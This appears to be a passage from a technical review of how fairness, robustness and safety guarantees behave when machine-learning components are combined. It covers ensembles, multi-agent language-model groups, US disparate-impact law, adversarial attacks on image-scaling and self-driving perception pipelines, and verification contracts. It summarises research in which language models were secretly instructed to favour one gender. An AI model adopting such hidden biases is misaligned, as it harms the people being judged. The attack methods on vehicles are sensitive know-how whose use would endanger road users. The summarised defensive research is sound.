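Averaging the outputs of several networks usually raises accuracy, but more for some people than for others. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 image classifiers and compared ensembles of ten networks with their own members on 15 tasks. Most tasks used face photographs from the FairFace and UTKFace collections, and the rest used chest X-rays. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points. A positive number in the last two columns means the ensemble was less fair than its average member.

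| Task | Groups compared | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, FairFace | Men and women | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Age, UTKFace | Men and women | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Race, UTKFace | Younger and older | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Gender, FairFace | Younger and older | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The largest changes in fairness were for the worse, but on some tasks the ensemble was slightly fairer than its members. On the X-rays, where averaging improved performance only a little, fairness also changed little.

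Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the effect to disagreement among the networks being averaged. As with pooled forecasts, averaging helps more where the networks disagree more, so some groups can gain more than others. To test this, they trained networks to tell T-shirts from shirts, using inputs made of two pictures. The two pictures were identical for one group of inputs and different pictures of the same type of garment for the other. The networks disagreed more about the inputs with different pictures, and only that group benefited from averaging.

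This evidence against composition is weaker than it may seem. The effect appeared mainly where the single networks already had gaps of more than 5 points, so averaging slightly increased unfairness that was already there. The effect was also easy to correct by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group, a method Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. When Schweighofer and colleagues did this on the FairFace age task, the ensemble's unfairness fell back to the level of its members without losing accuracy.

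### Corrections applied in sequence

Developers can also correct the same bias more than once, for example by reweighting the training data and later adjusting the model's decisions. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested nine sequences of corrections on seven datasets on topics such as credit, mortgages and reoffending. They measured fairness by dividing the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates.

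The effect of a second correction depended on how much unfairness the first had left. Where the ratio started below 0.6 and correcting the data left it below 0.8, a later step called reject option classification helped every time. It changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. But where the first correction had already brought the ratio close to 1, a second one often overshot and made the model substantially unfair to the group it had originally favoured, even though each correction could improve a biased model when used alone.

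Nagireddy and colleagues found no sequence of corrections that was best in general. In two datasets, on bank marketing and on access to bank accounts in Africa, a correction during training followed by reject option classification overshot badly. One of these models had been quite unfair to begin with, so a second correction can overshoot even when the initial bias is large.

### Groups of language models

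Language models in a group can influence each other's answers, unlike the networks in an ensemble. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three models discuss whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a person was a bad credit risk. They built 20 groups from ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and let each group talk for up to five rounds. They tried two formats, one where models saw the discussion so far and one where they first wrote independent drafts. The numbers below are differences in accuracy between men and women on the income task, in percentage points.

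| Group | Members alone | Shared discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first group was less fair than any of its members, and the second was fairer than all of them. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a group's bias cannot be predicted from its members' biases. But the income test covered only 488 people. If a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, four more mistakes about women would change the gap by about 2.5 points. The table has no error bars, and chance could explain much of the variation.

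In the median group, discussion made this gap 3% smaller on income and 8% smaller on credit than it was for a member working alone. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap was at least 38% larger on income and 45% larger on credit. These are relative changes, so a gap that grows from 1 to 2 points counts as a 100% increase. There were only 12 groups for income and 8 for credit, so the extreme figures are based on very few cases.

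Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the parts biased on purpose in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*. They secretly instructed language models to favour female or male students when predicting who would pass a course, then measured how far the predicted failure rates shifted in that group's favour. In their largest system, one language model explained patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a conventional statistical model made a separate prediction. A third language model judged between the two predictions when they disagreed.

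Wu and colleagues report that biasing all the language models shifted the results by more than the sum of the separate shifts. For Gemini 3, the separate shifts in favour of female students were 7.7, 10.3 and 0.8 points, which add up to 18.8, and the joint shift was 36.6. This makes sense, because a biased judge has an effect only when the predictions disagree, and a biased predictor creates more disagreements. But the joint shift exceeded the sum for only two of the five models:

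| Model | Sum of separate shifts | Joint shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |

The statistical model was a useful safeguard. When only the predicting model was biased, the average shift towards female students was 74% smaller with the statistical model than in a system of two language models without it.

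Groups can also be fairer than their members. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility (2026)*, two language models negotiated over which hospital patients to treat first. One followed an ethical framework, and the other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour some demographic groups over clinical need. Neither model's own allocation was ethically adequate, but their agreed allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone.

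### Where the law measures fairness

US employment law needs a rule on whether to judge a hiring process by its stages or by its final result. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a neutral-looking requirement can be unlawful for its "disparate impact" if it disproportionately excludes a group and the employer cannot show that the requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

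In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths guideline, if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, this generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The agencies applied this test to the whole selection process first. If the final result passed, they usually did not ask the employer to examine the separate stages. Employers came to rely on this "bottom line" as a defence in court.

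The Supreme Court rejected the defence in Connecticut v. Teal (1982). A state agency required employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors to pass a written test, and then chose whom to promote from those who passed. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The figures were as follows:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
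| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% | 2.49 |
| Promoted, as a share of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths guideline, but the process as a whole favoured Black candidates. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the final result did not excuse the test. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting some Black candidates did not make up for using the test to exclude others. The dissenters replied that disparate impact claims are about groups, and that the process had not disadvantaged Black candidates as a group.

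Conversely, several stages that each pass the guideline can fail it together. An employee may find such a process hard to challenge, because since 1991 the statute has required the person suing to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. The exception is a process whose elements cannot be separated for analysis, which counts as one practice. That exception seems to suit a system that multiplies two scores, because neither score selects anyone by itself. It suits a series of filters less well, because an auditor can measure each filter's pass rates.

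### Enforcement and audits at the end of 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and anyone who sues must show that the disparity was caused by the challenged practice rather than another of the employer's practices. That would make it even harder to challenge unfairness that arises only from a combination.

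Former federal equal-employment officials dispute the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long allowed such claims without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and employees can still cite Teal as precedent in private lawsuits.

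The agencies have begun to act on it. The government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects this to have little practical effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

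In December the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop collecting large companies' annual counts of workers by race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators used these counts to decide which employers to examine more closely, though the counts describe a company's workforce, not its hiring stages. The EEOC's chair argues that companies misused the data to make decisions based on race and sex, and that the agency can still demand such data in an investigation.

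New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of each automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark and does not require an audit of the whole hiring process.

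The city's rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. But a tool's pass rates depend on who reaches it, so it can look fair in the pooled data and still be unfair in one employer's process.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss a gap near the top, as it does in Wang and colleagues' artificial data. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped scores with the same median, but the second group's scores are only two-thirds as spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the auditor finds perfect parity. But an employer that interviews only people who score at least 1.5 of the first group's standard deviations above the median would interview 6.7%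 of the first group and 1.2% of the second.

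## Attacks on whole perception pipelines, from 2019

Researchers have found that a robustness test of one component can overstate or understate the robustness of a whole system that processes camera images. A fixed step before a robust network can leave the system easy to fool, and later stages can correct the errors of a fragile network.

### Shrinking the picture

Most image classifiers accept only one size of image, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the software shrinks larger pictures to fit. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can prepare a picture whose content changes when it is shrunk. One of their pictures looked like a sheep at full size but like a wolf after shrinking, and the network labelled it a wolf. Baidu's online service labelled a similar picture a grey wolf with a score of 94%. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft,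 Aliyun and Tencent.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues explained why in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). Common methods for shrinking images compute each new pixel from a few old ones and ignore the rest. In one of their examples, the software shrinks a row of nine pixels to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second copies the seventh, so the other six have no effect. If the software treats columns the same way, only 9 of the 81 pixels in a nine-by-nine picture affect what the network receives, though a person looking at the picture sees mostly the other 72.

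A robustness guarantee for the network covers only small images close to the one it would otherwise have received, but the attack replaces that image entirely. If the new image differs from the old by 0.3 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has a Euclidean size of about 116. The guarantees from randomized smoothing described earlier cover changes of around 0.5.

This can happen even when shrinking the picture does not magnify a change. A method that copies one pixel in nine has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the network's guaranteed radius still applies to the full-size picture. But a change much larger than that radius can go unnoticed if it is confined to a ninth of the pixels.

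The remedy is to change the shrinking step. Making the network more robust doesn't help, since its output may well be correct for the image it receives. One way to change the step is to use area scaling, which averages all the old pixels in each block. To change a new pixel, an attacker then has to change the whole block by the same amount on average, which people would notice. Quiring and colleagues also developed a defence that cleans the pixels the software will use before it shrinks the picture. They report that this defence stops every variant of the attack, even when the attacker knows about the defence.

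*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) likewise concludes that these attacks are easy to detect and defeat once developers know about them. Developers also have to protect their training data. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an attacker can alter training pictures so that the harmful changes appear only after the pictures are shrunk.

### Detection followed by tracking

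In a self-driving car, a detector marks the objects in each video frame, and a tracker links these marks into paths over time. Detectors make occasional mistakes, so trackers start or drop a path only after consistent results over several frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting for video with 30 frames per second, in which the tracker starts a path once the detector has found an object in 6 frames in a row and drops the path after 60 frames without the object.

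To erase an object, an attacker would then have to fool the detector 60 times in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that this requires a success rate of over 98% per frame, which no attack had reached at the time. Even that rate may be too low, because if the frames were independent, an attack that fooled the detector in 59 of 60 frames on average would fool it 60 times in a row only 36% of the time.

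But a tracker can also preserve a brief error. It estimates each object's speed, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and accepts a detection near that position as the same object. Suppose that for a few frames the detector places a parked car slightly closer to the road than it is. The tracker then calculates that the car is moving into the road. When the detector is right again, the real car may be too far from the predicted position to match. The false path can survive for another 60 frames, or two seconds, and may cause an emergency stop. A similar error can make a car ahead appear to move out of the way, and the tracker may then have no path for the real car for 6 frames.

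Jia and colleagues tested such an attack on 20 video clips. It succeeded almost every time if it fooled the detector for three frames in a row, whereas hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. Three slightly misplaced detections can create a phantom car in the tracker's output, even though 59 missed frames may do no harm. The researchers picked the clips by hand as suitable and measured the tracker's output on these recordings, without testing the attack on a moving car.

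### Stop signs and simulated cars

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied whether detection errors change how a complete self-driving car behaves. They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier attacks, filmed them from the road, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers, and made it miss stop signs at the same rates.

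The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. The other attacks had average miss rates between 5% and 53%. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The attacks worked mainly at long range, where the sign is small in the image. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker had a path for the sign in time for the car to brake.

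Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances at which a detection still affects whether the car stops in time. The table gives their results for one detector, YOLOv2, at 25 mph, with ten simulated runs per row.

| Attack | Signs missed, all distances | Signs missed, critical distances | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| Partly redesigned, version 1 | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
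| Partly redesigned, version 2 | 78.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Fully redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

The usual component-level score rises by only 3 points between the first two rows, but the car goes from always stopping to almost never stopping.

The outcome also depends on components that nobody attacked. An original attack on another detector, YOLOv5, caused no violations at 35 mph in the main test. With gentle braking, the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the tracker dropped an object after 6 missed frames, and in 50% when it dropped an object after 5. With harder braking, which lets the car react later, the rate was zero for both trackers.

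Later stages protected the car less well in tests with pedestrians. Earlier researchers had designed a patterned T-shirt to hide its wearer from detectors. Used unchanged, it led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

Most of the same researchers later tested real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put altered stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove four recent car models from popular brands past them. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack succeeded every time in 2 combinations and failed every time in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. In the papers that introduced the attacks, the average success rate was 51.6% when tested on research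 models.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One of the attacks had worked only 18.9% of the time on research models, so a commercial system can also be easier to fool than the models researchers test.

Wang and colleagues discovered that three of the four cars memorise a sign until they pass it. After a sign had been visible for one second, these cars still reacted to it a minute later. This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $f_j$ be the chance that the attack works in stretch $j$. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are

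$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{fake a sign}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-f_j).$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, an attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and fakes one 97% of the time. The average success rate per frame is 50% in both cases.

Including memory in the calculation can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. One published method hid a stop sign from its target detector in 87% of frames and created a fake one about a third as often. When Wang and colleagues included memory, hiding the sign succeeded 45% of the time and creating a fake one succeeded 88% of the time.

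Memory can't fully explain the commercial results, though. The one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and both successful attacks were on a car that has it. The tests also took place at 5 mph, which gives a car more than 20 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, so the attacks may work better at normal speeds.

### Newer driving systems

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested a driving agent that uses a language model to interpret camera images. In a simulator, they removed the stop sign from a junction and placed pedestrians there. The pedestrians' shirts showed a red flower, altered so that a detector would mistake it for a stop sign. When there were two pedestrians, each shirt showed half of the picture.

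| Pedestrians | Stop-sign reports per run | Full stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One, standing | 18.2 | 0 |
| One, walking | 11.4 | 0 |
| Two, standing | 25.8 | 0 |
| Two, walking alongside the car | 22.3 | 5 |

Two standing pedestrians produced the most false reports but no stops. The paper suggests this may be because walking pedestrians stayed in view longer, so repeated reports slowed the car before it reached the junction.

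The evidence that the alteration itself mattered is weaker. Two walking pedestrians with the unaltered flower caused 3 stops, and two in plain clothes caused 1. Each condition had only ten runs, so chance could explain these differences. The study also covers only one agent at one junction.

Other attacks have succeeded against complete systems. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patterns designed against a complete driving model steered a physical test vehicle as the attackers intended in every run, although it was always instructed to go straight. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road made automated lane-centring systems steer vehicles out of their lane before a driver could react. The paper argues for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle's movements affect what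 its camera records next.

### Finding the component at fault

An end-to-end test can show that a system fails without showing which component is responsible. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, tried to identify the responsible component in a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. The system's detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs, and sends some of them to one of five classifiers, including one that reads speed limits. This is an example of gating.

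SETA does not require correct answers for the test pictures. It runs the system on a picture and on a copy with added fog, snow, blur or other corruption, then compares each component's two outputs. A classifier passes if its label stays the same. The detector passes if it reports no new objects and the objects it still finds keep their labels and almost the same positions. SETA then estimates

$$FC_i = P(\text{component } i \text{ deviates} \mid \text{the system fails})$$

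and divides each value by the sum over all components, to give each one a share of the blame.

The test pictures triggered only two of the five classifiers. For all ten corruptions that Chowdhury and D'Souza list, the detector scored highest, followed by the speed-sign classifier and then the main-signal classifier. The published scores are shares and should add up to 1, but they don't, so only their order is informative.

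Even the order of the scores needs careful interpretation, because SETA counts the system as failing whenever any component deviates, including when a later stage would have kept the error from affecting the output. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, SETA also counts a deviation for the classifier, because the classifier did not run when it should have. It therefore attributes some of the detector's failures to the classifiers. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores are correlations and do not establish causes.

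They also checked SETA on three image classifiers whose accuracy they had measured separately. Its estimates were within 2 points of the measured values. The estimates ranked the wrong network last, but the two least accurate networks were almost tied.

### Certifying networks together with rules

When engineers know exactly how the components are connected, they can sometimes calculate a guarantee for the whole system. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studied systems in which several networks each output a probability and a reasoning component combines these probabilities using rules such as "every cat is an animal". An attacker who fools only the cat-detecting network creates a contradiction, which makes the system less likely to report a cat.

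To obtain the guarantee, Yang and colleagues first use an existing method, such as randomized smoothing, to bound how far each network's probability can move under any allowed change to the input. They then calculate how far the final answer can move if the probabilities vary freely within those bounds.

In a simplified version of their example, let $p_c$ be one network's probability that a picture shows a cat, and $p_a$ another's that it shows an animal. If the rule gives a cat that is not an animal a tenth of its normal weight, the final odds of a cat are

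$$\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,\big(p_a + 0.1\,(1-p_a)\big).$$

Suppose a picture shows a stop sign, and the networks' certificates guarantee that $p_c$ stays at most 80% and $p_a$ at most 10%. The cat network alone could give the wrong answer. But the final odds are at most $4 \times 0.19 = 0.76$, a probability of 43%, so the whole system is guaranteed to answer that there is no cat.

This calculation can be intractable for reasoning components in general. Yang and colleagues found workable methods for two kinds of probabilistic model, Markov logic networks and certain Bayesian networks, provided the model's ordinary answers are feasible to compute. On pictures of primates, with rules based on species classification, they certified over 50% robustness even when an attacker could target half of the networks with changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5. For extracting information from stock news, they certified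 almost 100% robustness even when the attacker could shift every network's confidence by up to 0.5.

The rule in the cat example can also make the system easier to attack. Suppose a picture does show a cat, with $p_c$ at 80% and $p_a$ at 95%, so that the final probability is 79%. An attack that lowers only $p_a$ to 10% reduces the final probability to 43%, and the system misses the cat even though the cat network's output has not changed. This is the reverse of the stop sign example, where the system was robust although the cat network was not. A component's robustness score therefore puts no lower or upper limit on the system's score unless one also knows how the components are connected.

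## Contracts and other rules for combining guarantees, from 2021

Differential privacy limits how much the published results of an analysis can reveal about any one person. Unlike robustness, parity and calibration, it still holds when analyses are combined, and its definition shows what those other properties lack. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006, and Dwork later wrote *Fairness Under Composition* with Ilvento.

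### A property designed to compose

A randomised analysis $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and says yes for heads or no for tails. People whose true answer is yes then say yes 75% of the time, and the others say yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

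If the survey asks again and everyone tosses new coins, the chances of two yes answers are 56.25% and 6.25%. The ratio is now 9, and $\varepsilon$ has doubled to 2.2. The losses always add in this way, because the probabilities of independent results multiply:

$$P(M_1(D) = a)\,P(M_2(D) = b) \le e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}\, P(M_1(D') = a)\,P(M_2(D') = b).$$

Applying a function $g$ to the result $M(D)$ cannot weaken the guarantee if $g$ does not use the data again. Any set of values of $g$ corresponds to some set $S$ of results of $M$, and the definition already covers every such set.

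An ordinary robustness test covers only a classifier's decision, so it gives no protection when the next component uses the score behind that decision. Differential privacy covers the whole output. It also holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whereas parity and calibration are averages over a population, and a gate can change that population. Every differentially private analysis starts from the same raw data and measures its privacy loss in the same unit.

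The rule for adding losses also requires fresh randomness in each analysis. Suppose one component uses a coin toss to decide whether to reverse a person's answer before publishing it, and another publishes the result of that toss. Each output alone reveals nothing about the answer, so $\varepsilon = 0$ for both, but together they reveal it. Designers can avoid this by generating new random numbers each time. RandomizeThenClassify and randomized smoothing also work because the designer controls the randomness, but designers can't simply choose to make the errors of two trained networks independent.

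Differential privacy composes in the weaker form, with a computable loss. After 20 analyses with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, the total $\varepsilon$ is 2, and some combinations of results may be up to 7.4 times as likely with one person's data as with another's. Keeping the total small requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

### Contracts

For other properties, engineers can write a contract, a statement that a component guarantees something about its output whenever its input meets stated assumptions. Suppose a car has one module that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and another that decides when to brake:

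| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No rain or snow | The estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance |
| Controller | The estimate is within 3 metres of the true distance | The car brakes fully whenever the true distance is 30 metres or less |

The controller can keep its guarantee by braking whenever the estimated distance is 33 metres or less. It assumes that the estimate is within 3 metres of the true distance, and the perception module guarantees that it is within 2. Together, the modules therefore guarantee full braking at 30 metres in dry weather.

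If the firm switches to a perception module that is accurate only to within 4 metres, the module's contract no longer guarantees what the other contract assumes. At a true distance of 30 metres the estimate could be 34, and the car would not brake. An engineer can find this mismatch by comparing the two contracts before anyone builds or tests the car. A replacement that guarantees more or assumes less can never invalidate the argument.

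### Why learned models resist contracts

A contract for the perception module has to define a correct output for every input it covers. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is in effect its training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between the examples.

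Kästner and colleagues add that developers often use machine learning because they have no specification. They discuss a system that captions pictures. A detector lists the objects it finds, a language model turns the list into 500 possible sentences, and a ranker picks one. For one picture, the caption described a blender on a cake, although there was no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Without specifications, there was no clear way to decide which component was at fault.

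Correcting a component's output could even make the result worse. A second picture showed a teddy bear and a keyboard, and the caption wrongly mentioned a computer. Researchers corrected the detector's list by hand, removing the computer and setting the confidence of every real object to 100%. The new caption added a person wearing glasses, although the detector had not reported a person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the glasses now had more weight, and that the language model rated a person with glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear with glasses.

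*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), the original study of this system, found that correcting the ranker helped more than correcting any other component. Correcting the activities in the detector's list helped less, partly because the language model often failed to form sensible sentences from them.

### Improvements that harm the system

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the later components to adapt to the better input does not always solve this problem. They call an improvement self-defeating if it makes one model better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained. They found such cases in experiments with a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

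They split the later model's error into parts, any of which can grow when the earlier model improves:

- The earlier model may discard information that its own test ignores. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which harms a later model that identifies breeds.
- The later model may be too simple to use the better input. In one of their illustrations, more accurate points were harder to separate with a straight line, and the later model could only draw straight lines.
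- The later model may have too little training data. In another illustration, the better input called for a more complicated boundary, which six training examples were not enough to find.

Improving one model can also make a system worse when a later model combines its output with another's. Suppose 70% of pictures are taken by day and the rest at night. Model V is always right by day and right half the time at night, so its accuracy is 85%. Model U is always right at night and right half the time by day, so its accuracy is 65%. A later model that knows the time of day can use V by day and U at night, and reach 100%. If a copy of V replaces U, that component's accuracy rises from 65% to 85%, but the system's falls from 100% to 85%, and retraining the later model can't recover the loss.

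A minimum accuracy is a poor contract for a component, because a more accurate replacement may lack a property that the next component relied on.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

In 2018, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed contracts for verifying autonomous systems that contain deep networks. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a general tool for this kind of analysis. The tool accepts mathematical proofs for components that engineers can specify, simulation tests for those they cannot, and outside guarantees such as a manufacturer's.

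A tested contract holds only with some probability. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, they fail with probabilities of at most $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, so both hold with a probability of at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

This rule, known as the union bound, is valid whether or not the failures tend to occur together. But the guarantee weakens with every component, so ten contracts at 99% together guarantee only 90%. The tool, however, assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Two test results that each hold with 99.9% confidence then give a combined result with 99.8% confidence.

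Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated emergency braking system. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the system uses the median. The radar's error stays within a known limit if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's error does if there is no rain or snow. If two of the three errors are within the limit, the median's error is too, so the system needs no perception tests when both conditions hold. Both conditions held in 35% of cases, which left the whole testing budget for the rest. Vin and colleagues also proved that the controller brakes when the estimated distance is too short, and assumed that the brakes work as expected at least 99% of the time.

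The table gives the guaranteed probability that the car keeps its distance:

| Simulation time | Testing under all conditions | Using the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.9% | 49.1% |
| 15 minutes | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| 1 hour | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 8 hours | 91.6% | 94.6% |

With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a stronger result than 8 hours without them. But the result applies only to the simulated car, and the example contains no neural network, since the "camera" is the true distance plus a little random noise. The method also takes skilled work, because someone has to write the contracts and prove by hand what the software cannot. Vin and colleagues call some of these proofs highly non-trivial.

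### Combining calibrated monitors

A contract's assumptions can stop being true while a system is running. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents CoCo, a framework for estimating whether they still hold. Engineers first prove that a system with a neural controller is safe under certain assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and they calibrate each monitor separately. They combine the monitors' outputs into one probability that the proof still applies.

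If safety requires two assumptions, the obvious method is to multiply the outputs $M_1$ and $M_2$. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the monitors' maximum calibration errors, meaning the largest gap at any level of confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the product's expected calibration error is at most

$$\max\!\Big[4e_1e_2,\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Big].$$

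If both maximum errors are 0.05 and both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is about 0.14. The limit given for a weighted average is never below 0.5. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, the equal-weight average of their probabilities is 50%, but the chance that both hold is zero.

The proof for the product requires, among other things, that the two assumptions hold or fail independently among cases with the same combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues consider independence a cautious assumption unless the two can fail from a shared cause. Their warning applies to backup systems, where safety needs only one of the two assumptions to hold. If each holds 90% of the time, independence implies that at least one holds 99% of the time, but if they always fail together, the true figure is 90%. When safety needs both assumptions and they always fail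 together, the product is too cautious, because it gives 81% when the true figure is 90%.

The framework also has to connect the assumptions with safety, because a system may stay safe by luck after an assumption fails. The calibration error for safety is at most the combined monitor's error plus an upper bound on how often the system stays safe in this way.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car has to gather speed and reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, but the hill may be steeper than the proof assumes. In the other, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins gets stuck in a third of runs. The published version by Ruchkin and colleagues gives these expected calibration errors for predictions of safety:

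| Prediction | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.079 |

The product was clearly better than either monitor for the car, but hardly better than the first monitor for the underwater vehicle. The comparison also favours the product, because each monitor was designed to predict one assumption, not safety. On their own assumptions, the car's first monitor had an error of 0.021 and its second 0.157. The product had an error of 0.087 in predicting whether both assumptions held, so multiplying did not make the car's monitors better calibrated for the task they were built for.

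Logistic regression did best or tied for best in both systems, but it has to learn from data on both monitors and both assumptions together. The product needs no joint data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

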